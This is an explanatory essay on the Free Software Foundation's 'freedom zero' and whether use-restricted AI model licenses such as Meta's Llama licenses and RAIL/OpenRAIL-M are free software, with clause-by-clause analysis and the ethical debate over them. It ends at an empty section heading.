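# The Free Software Foundation's Freedom Zero and Use-Restricted AI Model Licenses

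## What does freedom zero require of a license?

The Free Software Foundation (FSF) is a nonprofit that campaigns for people's right to control the software they use. The programmer Richard Stallman started it on October 4, 1985 (Free Software Foundation, 2024) to support the GNU Project, his effort to build an operating system that anyone could run, study, change and share. The FSF wrote the GNU General Public License (GPL), which covers the Linux kernel and much other software. It also maintains the Free Software Definition, which lists the four permissions users must have for the FSF to call a program free. The first, known as freedom zero, is the freedom to run the program for any purpose. Many developers now publish AI models under licenses that forbid specified uses, and the FSF has judged two prominent groups of these, Meta's Llama licenses and the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), to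 be nonfree.

Copyright law reserves to a program's author the right to copy, change and distribute it, so other people need a license to do these things. The license states what the copyright holder allows and on what conditions. Free software relies on copyright law just as proprietary software does, and *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026), from the FSF's European sister organization, the FSFE, calls copyright "a foundational pillar" of free software's legal framework. Some licenses are based on contract instead, which allows a much wider range of conditions. The FSF is wary of these licenses. If one restricts users in an unusual way that the free software definition does not list as legitimate, the GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* warns that "we will probably conclude it is nonfree."

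The word "free" refers to liberty and has nothing to do with price. Robertson (2026), in *Free as in freedom or free as in beer*, imagines a food pantry choosing between two programs. One costs nothing, but the pantry may not open it up, alter it or give a copy to the pantry across town. The other comes with permission to do all of that, and a developer charges to set it up. Only the second is free software. The four freedoms are:

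- Freedom 0: to run the program as you wish, for any purpose.
- Freedom 1: to study how the program works and change it. This requires the source code, the form of a program that programmers write and edit.
- Freedom 2: to pass on copies.
- Freedom 3: to pass on copies of your own modified versions, which again requires the source code.

A program is free if its users have all four freedoms, and nonfree otherwise. The FSF acknowledges that some nonfree licenses fall further short than others, but writes that "we consider them all equally unethical."

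### The text and history of freedom zero

Under the definition, freedom zero covers any kind of person or organization, any kind of computer system, and "any kind of overall job and purpose." Users must be free to run the program without having to communicate about it with the developer or anyone else. The user's purpose matters, not the developer's. If a developer writes a program for hospitals, an arms maker that obtains a copy may run it for its own purposes, but may not impose those purposes on the next person who gets a copy.

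Each part of that wording disqualifies a familiar kind of license. An academic-only license fails because it excludes some persons, and one that bars military work fails because it excludes some purposes. A license that lets anyone run the program but requires them to register first or report what they do with it fails because it imposes a duty to communicate. Noncommercial licenses fail too, and the GNU Project gives a practical reason: free programs cannot displace proprietary ones if businesses may not use them. Software is also not free if the developer can revoke the license, or retroactively add restrictions to it, when the user has done nothing wrong.

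Freedom zero was the last of the four freedoms to be added. The FSF published its first definition of free software in 1986 as running prose, and around 1990 it had a list of three freedoms, numbered 1 to 3. It then realized that the list needed to mention the freedom to run the program explicitly. The FSF thought this freedom was "clearly more basic than the other three," so it put it first and numbered it zero to avoid renumbering the rest. Later revisions addressed misreadings. One clarified that the user's purpose is the one that matters, and several others distinguished permission to run a program from what the program can do.

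### Permission from the author and permission from the law

A license that permits every use does not make every use legal, because copyright holders can give up only their own power to object. The police and the courts can still act against someone who uses free software to commit fraud, but the program's author has no separate claim against that person for using the program that way.

A use restriction gives the developer a separate claim against users over the listed uses, including uses that are lawful where the user lives. A person can therefore defend freedom zero and still want the law to punish harmful acts, while objecting to the developer having a say as well.

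The Free Software Definition distinguishes export laws from license conditions. Governments sometimes forbid sending software to certain countries. The GNU Project concedes that developers cannot override such rules, but says they must "refuse to impose them as conditions of use." This is because an American export rule binds people within American jurisdiction, while a license condition applies to every copy and would bind users in countries that never adopted the rule. A license may mention export regulations. It may even require obedience to a regulation that is trivial for free software, though the FSF considers this a risk because a later change in the law could make the requirement nontrivial and the program nonfree.

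### What a program may do and what it can do

Freedom zero means nobody forbids or stops the user from running the program. It does not mean the program will do what the user wants. The GNU Project gives the example of code that arbitrarily rejects certain meaningful inputs. Such code may be useless, but it does not breach freedom zero, because users who have freedoms 1 and 3 can remove the part that rejects those inputs and share the modified version.

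The FSF wrote this with ordinary programs in mind, but it applies fairly clearly to AI models. Developers train many models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. By the definition's reasoning, a trained refusal limits what the model does and is compatible with freedom zero as long as users may retrain the model to remove it and share the result. A license clause that forbids users to seek the same help breaches freedom zero, even if the model itself refuses nothing.

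### Is the GPL restrictive too?

The GPL is a copyleft license, which means that anyone who passes on a program it covers must pass on the same freedoms. Critics of the FSF often reply that this, too, is a restriction imposed for moral reasons. Readers made this point in April 2026 in comments on Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*, a news item on the FSF's verdict on RAIL. One wrote that the GPL "has a whole list of restrictions" and that even the very short MIT license has some obligations. Another said that the FSF has long favored licenses that restrict actions it considers harmful.

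The GPL imposes conditions on a company only when it gives a copy of the program to somebody else. Until then, the company can run the program for any purpose and modify it for internal use without telling anyone. A use restriction, by contrast, applies even to a person who only runs the program and never shares it.

The GNU Affero General Public License (AGPL) requires people who modify a program and let others use it over a network to offer those users the source code, even if they distribute no copies of the program. This is close to a condition on running the program, but the free software definition accepts it as a rule about versions that someone puts "into public use." The distinction between running a program and passing it on therefore doesn't fully explain what freedom zero requires of a license. Like the GPL, the AGPL applies the same terms whatever the program is used for, whereas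 a use restriction forbids some purposes. Under the AGPL, a surveillance company and a charity may both run the modified program for any purpose, and both must offer their network users the source code.

In the Free Software Foundation's *Various Licenses and Comments about Them*, a running list of verdicts, whether a license is free and whether it is copyleft are separate questions. (The FSF calls the MIT license by another name, Expat.)

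| License | Limits on purpose | Main duty to others | Free? | Copyleft? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expat (MIT) | None | Keep the copyright notice on copies | Yes | No |
| GPL version 3 | None | Give recipients the source code and the same freedoms | Yes | Yes |
| AGPL version 3 | None | As the GPL, and offer source code to network users of a modified version | Yes | Yes |
| A license with use restrictions | Listed uses forbidden | Varies; often, bind recipients to the same list | No | No |

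The FSF has held to this even when a use restriction would have served its own cause. In *Machine learning and copyleft*, a December 2016 post to a free software mailing list, Hartley (2016) asked whether a license could require anyone who distributes a trained model to publish the training program too. Stallman advised against doing this through the license of the training program or of the program that runs the model. He compared it to licensing an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) to run only free programs, which he considered unwise and which lawyers had told him was not a lawful use of copyright in the United States. At a conference in 2025, someone asked FSF staff whether their criteria for machine learning might cover environmental damage. An FSF speaker all but ruled it out, saying that if the FSF wrote in a limitation, even one its staff believed would benefit the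 world, "we can't call it free anymore."

Copyleft can also work directly against use restrictions. Some companies have added terms to a GNU license, such as the Commons Clause, which limits selling the software. In a November 2023 statement excerpted in Slashdot's *The FSF Condemns Unauthorized Derivatives of GNU Licenses*, the FSF pointed out that since 2007 its licenses have given users the right to remove such terms.

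### The same rule in the Open Source Definition

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) maintains a rival standard, the Open Source Definition, which has ten points and makes no appeal to ethics. Two of them address the same issue as freedom zero. Point 5 bars a license from discriminating against any person or group, and point 6 bars it from restricting use of the program in a specific field of endeavor, with business and genetic research as examples. A later proposal, the Open Weight Definition, adapts both points to an AI model's weights, the numbers that the model learns in training and needs in order to run. FOSS Force's *Is AI Compatible With Free Software?* prints a version in which point 6 still gives genetic research as an example.

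The FSF and the Open Source Initiative (OSI) agree on use restrictions, and a license that lists forbidden uses meets neither organization's standard. The OSI also describes open source AI in terms very close to the FSF's, as a system whose users are free to use, study, modify and share it. Its *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) discusses models by reference to the four freedoms. The two organizations disagree about training data.

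### Machine learning and the missing training data

Stallman first addressed the subject in the 2016 exchange with Hartley, where he compared a training program to a compiler, which turns source code into a form that a machine can run. In this analogy, the training data is the source code and the trained model is the compiled program, so releasing a model without its training data amounts to releasing a program without its source code.

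By August 2023 Stallman had moved to a simpler argument. When a member of a GNU mailing list asked whether the FSF would treat language models as "just data" or as something like compiled code, he replied that the question was not crucial, because in either case models "are part of the control over the system's behavior" and so should have a free license. He called this conclusion tentative. None of the models he had heard of had a free license. Some were secret, so people could use them only on the developer's server, and the rest had licenses that restrict freedom zero.

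The FSF went further on October 22, 2024, when it announced that a working group was drawing up criteria for free machine learning applications. It called the statement preliminary in its monthly newsletter, the *Free Software Supporter* (2024). The software must be free, and the training data and the scripts that process it must also "respect all users, following the four freedoms," so a free license on the model would not be enough.

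A model can therefore satisfy freedom zero and still be nonfree. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT license, which the FSF accepts as free and which lets anyone run R1 for any purpose. But DeepSeek did not publish the training data, so by the FSF's preliminary criteria users lack part of what they need to study and change the model, and the application is nonfree.

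The FSF accepted that a developer may have valid moral reasons to withhold data such as patients' medical records. It would still call the application nonfree, but using it could be "ethically excusable" if it did a specialized job vital to society, such as diagnosing disease. Even then, the component software would have to be free, and users would have to receive the application in a form that lets them train it further or retrain it from scratch. In an OSI forum thread, *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, a respondent who spoke for the OSI's drafting effort called this a remarkable admission from an organization that normally equates free with moral. He also took the FSF to be agreeing with the OSI that training data is not source code "in the usual sense," which would be a retreat from Stallman's compiler analogy.

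Kooyman and Siewicz, the FSF's executive director and licensing manager, gave a fuller account in early 2025 at FOSDEM, a developers' conference in Brussels. Their talk, *Free Software Foundation’s criteria for free machine learning applications*, presented work in progress. They said the difficulty lay in the freedoms to study and to modify, and had little to add on the freedom to run. They insisted on training data because, as far as they knew, further training cannot remove a bias a model has already learned, though they also listed this among their open questions. They set no deadline but said the work would not take years.

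Nearly two years later, the FSF appears not to have published final criteria. The December 1 issue of its *Free Software Supporter* (2026) has no item on them, though each issue covers only a month's news. The FSF has kept making the demand in particular disputes. According to Slashdot's *FSF Threatens Anthropic Over Infringed Copyright*, the FSF called in March 2026 for developers to share complete training inputs with every user, after finding that Anthropic's training data apparently included a book whose copyright the FSF holds. The FSF's April post on RAIL has the most detailed list so far of what users need: the complete training inputs, the training settings, the trained model, and the source code of the software for training, testing and running it.

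## Which clauses in the Llama and RAIL licenses breach freedom zero?

Meta releases Llama, its family of language models, under its own licenses. The FSF reviewed the *LLAMA 3.1 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT*, which covers Llama 3.1, released in July 2024. The agreement grants anyone who accepts it a worldwide, royalty-free license to use, copy, modify and distribute the model, including in commercial products. This grant would satisfy freedom zero on its own, but the conditions that follow withdraw part of it.

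### The acceptable use policy

The Llama 3.1 license incorporates Meta's *Llama 3.1 Acceptable Use Policy*, so a user who breaks the policy breaks the license. Meta may then terminate the license and require the user to delete the model. Under the policy, users promise not to use the model, "or allow others to use" it, for a long list of purposes. A commenter on Slashdot's *FSF* (2025), a news item about the FSF's verdict, counted 25.

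Much of what the policy forbids, such as terrorism, human trafficking and fraud, is already a crime in most countries. But the policy also rules out whole fields of lawful work. Nobody may use Llama 3.1 for military purposes, in the nuclear industry, to operate critical infrastructure or heavy machinery, or to create malicious code. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* gives the example of an electric company that wants help managing Burlington's power grid. The policy forbids this even if the company holds a government certificate as an operator of critical infrastructure. The company may still use Llama for work unrelated to running the grid.

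All of these clauses restrict the purposes for which the model may be used, so all of them breach freedom zero. That includes the ones that duplicate criminal law, because they give Meta its own claim against the user. Meta also decides what the words in the clauses mean. Its FAQ defines disinformation as false or misleadingly presented information that "is intended to (or does) mislead or deceive," which could cover an honest mistake.

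Meta invites researchers, universities and government agencies whose work is on the list to write in, and considers each request individually. The restriction still breaches freedom zero, under which users do not have to ask the developer.

Another possible problem is that the policy is a web page, and its opening lines give the address of the most recent copy. One Slashdot commenter concluded that Meta could change the rules at any time for people who already have the model. The agreement doesn't specify whether a revised policy binds existing users. If a revised policy does bind them, the license also fails the FSF's rule that a developer must not be able to add restrictions retroactively.

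### Large firms, competing models and Europe

Section 2 of the Llama 3.1 agreement excludes some users whatever their purpose. If a firm's products and those of its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly active users in the month before the model's release, the firm has no rights under the license. It must get a separate license from Meta, which Meta may refuse "in its sole discretion." The count includes users of products that don't use AI. The threshold applies only at the model's release, so a company that passes 700 million users a year later keeps its license.

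Very few companies are that large, and one Slashdot reader suspected that Meta picked the number to shut out its competitors. Section 2 also doesn't apply to anyone who receives the model inside another licensee's finished product. The clause still breaches freedom zero, which covers every person and organization, including a company with a billion users.

Developers often have a strong model write thousands of examples and then train another model on them. The Llama 3 license restricted this practice by prohibiting the use of the model or its output to improve any other large language model, except derivatives of Llama 3. The clause breached freedom zero because it forbade a purpose. The lawyer Kyle Mitchell's line-by-line comparison, *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024), shows that Meta dropped the ban in version 3.1.

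The new license instead requires developers who distribute a model trained on Llama 3.1's output to put "Llama" at the start of the model's name. This rule applies only to distribution, so it isn't a clear breach of freedom zero. It may still interfere with the freedom to share modified versions. The free software definition allows rules about how people package those versions if the rules don't substantively limit the freedom to release them, and it is arguable whether a compulsory brand name meets that condition.

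Meta's license for Llama 4, released in April 2025, excludes some users by location. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) withholds a license to the multimodal models, which take in images as well as text, from individuals domiciled in the European Union and companies with their principal place of business there. This covers every Llama 4 model, since all of them are multimodal. They may still be end users of products that others build on the models. The exclusion comes from Meta's license rather than European law. Like the 700-million-user clause, it breaches freedom zero because it withholds permission from some users for every purpose.

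According to Meta's FAQ, a company based outside the EU may have developers in its EU office work on the model and may sell the resulting product to European customers, but its EU-based affiliates may not take part in the development. An employee who lives in the EU may use the model for a non-EU employer's work, but not for personal projects.

The Llama 4 policy also forbids users to circumvent or remove the model's safety measures. This means they may not retrain the model to remove its refusals, so the clause restricts the freedom to modify the model as well as the freedom to run it.

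### Meta's newest models

Meta's current models belong to the Muse family, and their license terms vary. Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, under the Apache 2.0 license on August 10, 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Apache 2.0 is a free software license with no use restrictions, so it satisfies freedom zero.

Muse Spark Open is far larger, at 816 billion parameters. Meta released its weights on October 15, 2026, under a new Muse Model License. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) describes the license as having "limited commercial terms, which allow many developers to use the model for free." This implies that some commercial users need to pay or get separate permission. If so, the license breaches freedom zero, whether or not it also lists forbidden uses.

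Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta is keeping a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary. So as of late 2026, Meta offers a model that people may run for any purpose, but it isn't one of its strongest.

### RAIL and OpenRAIL

Unlike Meta, which writes licenses for its own models, the RAIL initiative writes licenses for other developers to adopt. A group of researchers and lawyers set it up in 2019 to promote use restrictions as a way of reducing harm from shared AI technology. The initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL* defines a RAIL license as one that forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes on the work, or something derived from it, to impose at least the same restrictions. Letters at the end of a license's name show what the restrictions cover: D for data, A for applications, M for models and S for source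 code. A RAIL-MS license restricts the use of a model and its source code.

The prefix "Open" in OpenRAIL means that the work is free of charge and that recipients may license their copies and derivatives however they choose, provided that the use restrictions stay attached. A RAIL license that requires royalties or forbids redistribution doesn't qualify, so research-only licenses can be RAIL but not OpenRAIL. The distinction doesn't matter for freedom zero, since both kinds forbid certain uses.

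In 2022 the initiative helped write a license for BLOOM, a large language model built by the international research workshop BigScience. BigScience then published a version that other projects could reuse, BigScience OpenRAIL-M. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* (2023), Mitchell pointed out that the GNU General Public License became "general" in the same way, as a reusable form of licenses written for particular programs.

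Similar clauses soon covered many prominent models. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) lists the Llama family, Google's Gemma family and many of DeepSeek's models. It notes that a French government center for digital regulation prefers very open models, but with a license that "does not allow unethical usage."

### BigScience OpenRAIL-M, clause by clause

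The license begins with a grant much like Apache 2.0's. It gives users a patent license and a perpetual, worldwide, royalty-free copyright license to reproduce, modify, sublicense and distribute the model. It also permits commercial use. The use restrictions apply to the model and its derivatives but not to the accompanying source code.

Paragraph 5 forbids the uses listed in Attachment A, and each item on the list breaches freedom zero because it limits what people may do with the model. Some items concern conduct that almost everyone condemns, such as exploiting minors or harassing people. Others cover ordinary professional work, such as giving medical advice, interpreting medical results, or generating information for use in the administration of justice, law enforcement, immigration or asylum processes. This last restriction would stop a police department from using the model to predict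 crime and, read literally, would stop a legal aid charity from using it to prepare an asylum application. Another item requires users to disclose that content is machine-generated when they publish it.

The flow-down clause in paragraph 4 requires anyone who distributes the model or a derivative to include the restrictions as an enforceable provision in the license or contract that governs it, and to notify recipients that the restrictions apply. If a startup fine-tunes the model and sells the result to a hospital, the startup must forbid the hospital to use it for medical advice. If the hospital passes the model on to a clinic, it must impose the same ban.

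The restrictions extend beyond copies of the weights because the license's definition of a derivative includes any model created by transferring patterns from the original's weights, activations or output to make the new model perform similarly. Suppose BLOOM were under this license and a developer trained a small model from scratch to imitate BLOOM's answers to a hundred thousand questions, a technique called distillation. The small model would contain none of BLOOM's weights, but it would inherit every restriction in Attachment A. The Llama 3.1 license is less demanding on this point. The naming requirement is the only duty mentioned in Meta's FAQ for a model trained on Llama's output.

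A flow-down clause spreads in the same way as copyleft, but it passes on prohibitions instead of freedoms. Under OpenRAIL-M, the startup in the example may keep its fine-tuned weights secret, charge for access and forbid its customers to modify anything, as long as the customers promise to observe Attachment A. But the startup could not release its model under the GPL, because the GPL doesn't allow distributors to add use restrictions.

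The Fair AI Public License has a separate "SD" variant for models derived from Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022 under a close relative of BigScience OpenRAIL-M. The variant has a copyleft clause that requires people who share modified models to pass on the same terms, but it also has to carry Stable Diffusion's use restrictions. Its drafters acknowledge in the text that it is therefore not a free software license. Only the holders of rights in Stable Diffusion could remove the restrictions.

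### The FSF's two verdicts

In January 2025, the FSF said of the Llama 3.1 license that "this is not a free software license and you should not use it," according to passages reproduced by Slashdot. It had reviewed the license because Meta was presenting it as if it gave users a degree of software freedom. The FSF objected that the license denies users their freedom and claims for Meta powers that belong to elected lawmakers. The same month, in an article excerpted in Slashdot's *Why the FSF is Structured the Way It Is*, the FSF's board wrote that any use restrictions society needs should be laws adopted democratically.

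A further complaint was that the Llama license "completely fails to address software freedom challenges inherent in such applications." This concerns the FSF's separate demand for training data, not forbidden uses, so it would still apply if Meta deleted the acceptable use policy and Section 2.

In April 2026 the FSF's licensing manager published "RAIL: Nonfree and unethical." *RAIL* (wxie, 2026) reproduces the summary, which argues from freedom zero alone that RAIL, like any license that denies users their freedom, is "by definition nonfree and unethical." The longer passages on Slashdot add that RAIL licenses don't require developers to provide source code or training inputs, so a developer can use one and still exercise power over users. This is true of OpenRAIL-M, as the startup example shows. The FSF also said the licenses help market machine learning unethically, behind "morally-loaded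 restrictions they purport to enforce."

The use restrictions are a stronger reason for calling RAIL licenses nonfree than the missing source code is. The MIT and Apache licenses don't require anyone to publish source code either, and the FSF accepts both as free. Every RAIL license is nonfree because of the use restrictions in Attachment A or its equivalent. BLOOM's developers, for example, released the underlying code on ordinary open source terms and put the restrictions on the model.

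The Open Source Initiative (OSI) reached the same conclusion about Llama without considering training data. When Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, the OSI's *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* objected to the limit on commercial use in paragraph 2 of the license and to the acceptable use policy. After the FSF's verdict, *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* agreed with the FSF and extended the judgment to all of Llama 3.x. The OSI had by then published a definition of open source AI but saw no need to use it, because the Llama licenses already failed the older standard for software.

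Meta described the models as open source on its Llama home page in January 2025, according to a Slashdot reader who quoted the page. Meta now includes the question "Are Llama models open source?" in its FAQ but doesn't answer yes or no. It calls the license "a bespoke commercial license" and says it balances open access with protections against misuse.

### A lecturer who needs malware

Suppose a lecturer lives in Lisbon and teaches computer security at a university there. She wants a model to write small pieces of malware for her students to take apart on machines with no internet connection. Assume the exercises are lawful in Portugal. Her position under four licenses is as follows.

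| License | May she run the model? | May she use it to write the exercises? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apache 2.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 | Yes | No, unless Meta gives permission |
| Llama 4, multimodal | Only within somebody else's product | No, unless Meta gives permission |
| BigScience OpenRAIL-M | Yes | Yes, if she discloses that a machine wrote them |

Apache 2.0 would let her use Muse Glimmer without asking anyone's permission. If the model refused to write malware, she could retrain it until it did and give the retrained version to her students. She would only have to include the license and keep the required notices.

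Llama 3.1's acceptable use policy forbids creating malicious code or helping others to create it, with no exception for teaching or defense. A teacher whose course involves writing such code could email Meta, describe the course and ask for an exception. Meta might well agree, since its FAQ names academic institutions among those that may apply. But she would still need an American company's permission to teach a lawful course.

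Meta grants no rights in Llama 4 to a person who lives in the EU, even if she only wants help drawing up a timetable. She could use a product that a non-EU company had built on Llama 4, because the policy exempts end users from the geographic exclusion, but the ban on malicious code would still apply to her.

BigScience OpenRAIL-M has no item on malware, and its ban on illegal uses doesn't cover a lawful exercise. The lecturer may go ahead if she labels the code as machine-generated, and if she gives her students copies of the model, she must bind them to Attachment A. The OpenRAIL license that the BigCode project wrote for its code-generating model, StarCoder, does prohibit generating malware. Even under the BigScience license, she may proceed only because the drafters left her subject off their list of banned uses. The same license would bar a colleague at the medical school from using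 the model to interpret test results.

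## Should a license forbid harmful uses?

The FSF's moral case for freedom zero rests largely on *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, a short essay its founder, Richard Stallman, wrote in 2012. He gives several reasons for keeping use restrictions out of licenses, and some are much stronger than others.

Stallman begins by noting that people disagree about what is wrong. The animal rights group PETA proposed a license that would forbid using a program to cause pain to any vertebrate. Other developers might ban drawings of Mohammad, experiments with embryonic stem cells or unauthorized copying of music. Stallman considers all four activities legitimate. He is also not a pacifist, and he has supported efforts to persuade armies to adopt free software because they can check it for back doors. He says readers may well disagree with these views, which he calls "precisely the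 point."

Restrictions would also accumulate, because an operating system combines hundreds of components by different authors. One author might ban use in meat processing, another might ban it only for pigs, and a third might allow use for any vegetable except spinach. Before each task, users would have to check the license of every component involved, including those that other programs use in the background. Stallman expects that most people would switch to proprietary systems.

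Stallman thinks restrictions would be wrong even if they worked, because developers should not have such power over users. He compares them to selling pens with conditions on what the buyer may write. Someone may use a pen to write orders to torture a dissident, but in his view that doesn't entitle the pen maker to control what people write. He says the same of text editors and compilers. He does allow developers to leave out features that would mainly serve uses they dislike.

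Finally, Stallman argues that states will ignore the terms. A license relies on the state to enforce it, so a state that practices torture will disregard a clause against torture. American courts have dismissed suits by torture victims on the grounds that their treatment is a national security secret, and he expects they would dismiss a developer's suit too.

The argument from disagreement counts against contested restrictions, such as Llama's ban on military use, but hardly at all against a ban on exploiting children. Stallman calls a clause against fraud superfluous where fraud is already a crime, but such a clause would let a developer sue when prosecutors do nothing. He wants torture stopped as much as anyone who would write a clause against it, so for acts that nearly everyone condemns, he has to rely on his comparison of programs to pens and his prediction about states.

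### The people on the receiving end

Freedom zero protects users from developers, but it doesn't protect the people users harm with the software. Matthew Garrett, a free software developer, raised this problem in September 2019. He wrote that copyleft stops your neighbor from denying other people the freedom to share your code, but not from using the code to deny them other freedoms. Governments were using technology for mass surveillance, detention and even genocide, he said, and programmers might feel "legitimately appalled" at helping. He had no solution and wasn't sure there was one that wouldn't do more harm than good, but he wanted the FSF to lead a discussion of whether "any purpose" was still the right standard.

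The Hippocratic License is the best-known attempt to act on this concern. The FSF lists version 1.1 as nonfree because it restricts the jobs people can use the software for, which "denies freedom 0." The entry, which Bandali (2020) revised to use the license's current name, gives no other reason and links to Stallman's essay.

The Organization for Ethical Source, which helped create the current version, 3.0, acknowledges that the license doesn't meet the Open Source Definition. It rejects the idea that technology is neutral and wants developers to consider the human rights of the people their software affects most, not only their own freedom and that of their users. The license also gives victims of abuses a right to sue over violations, so the developer isn't the only one who can enforce it.

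The organization replies to the objection that ethics vary by saying that it took its standards from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, two United Nations covenants and the International Labour Organization, and that most of the world's nations have agreed to these. This is a good answer to Stallman's examples, since none of those texts forbids animal experiments or spinach. But governments that accept the same treaty still disagree about what it requires. The Hippocratic License also has optional modules on subjects such as environmental justice and supply chains, so that each project can express its own values. Two projects that use the license may therefore forbid different things, which brings back some of the disagreement that relying on treaties was supposed to avoid.

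Mitchell, in *Heather Meeker on “Ethos Licensing”*, accuses critics of ethical licenses of a double standard. He argues that free software licensing was itself ethically motivated, and that the GPL created the problem of incompatible licenses that people now hold against ethical licenses. He says free software advocates call the rules they like "conditions" and the ones they dislike "restrictions". He asks why human rights campaigners should be free to use every tactic except licensing, which worked for Stallman.

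Mitchell is right that the FSF cannot object to using copyright for moral ends, since it does so itself. The FSF needs a reason why controlling people's purposes is worse than other kinds of control. It has a partial one: the GPL, unlike a use restriction, puts no conditions on people who only run the program. That explains why users should mind use restrictions, but it doesn't address Garrett's concern for people who aren't users.

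### What developers know about their models

The RAIL paper, *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020), puts more weight on the developer's expertise. It discusses a model that writes captions for images. According to its documentation, the model does badly in low light and always produces a caption, even for objects it never saw in training. A blind person who relied on it could come to harm, so a sample clause forbids using the model to identify things for visually impaired people. Another clause restricts a weather model to the northeastern United States, because its training data came from there. The paper presents these clauses as examples of what is possible, not necessarily as recommendations.

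*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a translation system that makes many errors, which may not matter for recreational use but could be dangerous with medical or legal documents. A legislature would struggle to write rules that account for such differences. Legislation is also slow. Contractor and colleagues note that American regulators did not sue Facebook until December 2020 over acquisitions that included its 2012 purchase of Instagram. They present licenses, which developers can use immediately, as a complement to legislation.

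Muñoz Ferrandis (2023), in *Responsible AI Licenses*, bases his argument on shared responsibility. He suggests, admitting this is a caricature, that a developer who picks an ordinary open source license is telling the public "I don't care" what happens next. In his view, a developer worried about misuse should tell users what they have to respect. Flow-down clauses then pass these requirements to everyone who receives the model or a derivative, and he expects them to become a community norm in time. On this view, enforcement is an ability and "not a duty," so a clause may be worth having even if nobody sues.

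It isn't clear that this norm is taking hold. McDuff and colleagues reported that RAIL licenses covered 24 percent of the licensed models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in January 2024. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* reports that about a year later the number of such models had grown, but their share had fallen to 12.1 percent, compared with 61.5 percent for open source licenses.

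A developer's knowledge of a model's faults is a better reason for a warning than for a ban. A blind person might prefer an unreliable caption to none, and can weigh the risk if the documentation describes the faults accurately. A ban can also remain after the fault is fixed. If somebody retrains the captioning model until it works well in the dark, and the license has a flow-down clause, blind people will still be barred from using the improved version.

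Expertise matters even less where the misuse is deliberate. One of the sample clauses forbids spreading "untrustworthy information, lies or propaganda." The developer may know better than anyone how convincing the model's false claims can be, but has no special authority on what counts as propaganda. A developer who foresees harm has some responsibility for it, but could meet it in ways other than a license clause, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or not releasing it.

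### Is a general-purpose model like a pen?

Stallman thinks that because a tool is useful for almost anything, its maker should have no say in what people do with it. Contractor and colleagues think this same range of uses is a reason for developers to keep some control, since they cannot foresee all the settings in which others will use their work. For example, one design of image model, trained on different sets of pictures, can recognize faces, find cancer in mammograms or pick out people from a drone.

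The pen comparison fails in one respect. A pen adds almost nothing to a torturer's abilities and is easy to replace, but a model can do work that its user couldn't do alone, and substitutes may be scarce. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, reportedly cost more than $10 million to train. A Slashdot reader commenting on the FSF's verdict on RAIL argued that governments are a special case, because they hold data that the public doesn't and could put AI on an armed drone.

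Stallman's advice to leave out unwelcome features is also harder to follow with a model. A text editor's developer chooses each feature separately, but a general-purpose model acquires many abilities together in training, and the same ability may have both good and bad uses. The model's developer can train it to refuse harmful requests, but people with the weights may be able to train the refusals away.

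So there is a stronger case for restricting what people do with models than what they do with pens, but that doesn't mean the maker should impose the restrictions. Cars are far more dangerous than pens, and we rely on traffic law to stop drunk driving, not on the carmaker's sales contract. Stallman's objection may even be stronger for models that are hard to replace, because their developers have more power over users than any pen maker does.

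In another 2012 essay, which Christopher Moran quotes in The Gradient's *Machine Learning, Ethics, and Open Source Licensing (Part II/II)*, Stallman accepts nonfree licenses for works of art and opinion, as long as the licenses permit sharing. People don't use those works to do practical jobs, so the argument about control doesn't apply to them. Language models do practical jobs, so the exemption wouldn't cover them.

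### Would standard clauses stop restrictions from piling up?

In their work on Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), McDuff and colleagues examined 77 clauses from seven licenses and found 22 kinds. Nearly all the licenses dealt with discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. They proposed a tool that builds a license from a common set of clauses, and the version they later put online has ten compulsory clauses and fifteen optional ones. People generated 308 licenses with it in its first 14 months, and *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* reports that half of them customized the clauses.

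Fifteen optional clauses can produce 2<sup>15</sup>, or 32,768, different lists. Standard wording makes each list quicker to read, but the restrictions still accumulate when components are combined. McDuff and colleagues concede that a work built from parts under different RAIL licenses will most likely have to meet the stricter set of restrictions. Suppose a company combines a speech recognizer whose license forbids use for medical advice with a language model whose license forbids military use. It can't sell the product for a hospital's advice line or an army's radio room.

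Standardization does limit the damage. If every developer used the tool, a product with hundreds of components could accumulate at most 25 prohibitions, and none would cover an idiosyncratic concern such as spinach. This is much better than the chaos Stallman describes, but a product subject to all 25 would still be unusable for a good deal of lawful work. In practice the total is higher, because Meta and Google also write their own lists.

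The Allen Institute for AI has already had to deal with restrictions that spread from one work to another. It first released Dolma, a dataset for training language models, under a license with use restrictions. It then switched Dolma to a more permissive license, which let it release its OLMo models, trained on that data, under Apache 2.0.

Moran thinks the problem of restrictions piling up is real for huge projects such as the Linux kernel but less serious for the many projects where one or a few people write most of the code. This doesn't really answer Stallman, who worried about many projects in one system, each with its own rules, rather than many contributors to one project.

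Moran is more persuasive on how to write the clauses. He warns against broad ones, such as the JSON license's requirement that people use the software "for Good, not Evil." His other example is the Do No Harm License, which excludes organizations that earn most of their income from activities that support nuclear energy or warfare. If a software library for building neural networks carried this license, nuclear reactor operators couldn't use it to help detect malware, though the public would surely want them to. Llama 3.1's ban on use in the nuclear industry raises the same problem.

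### Developers or legislatures?

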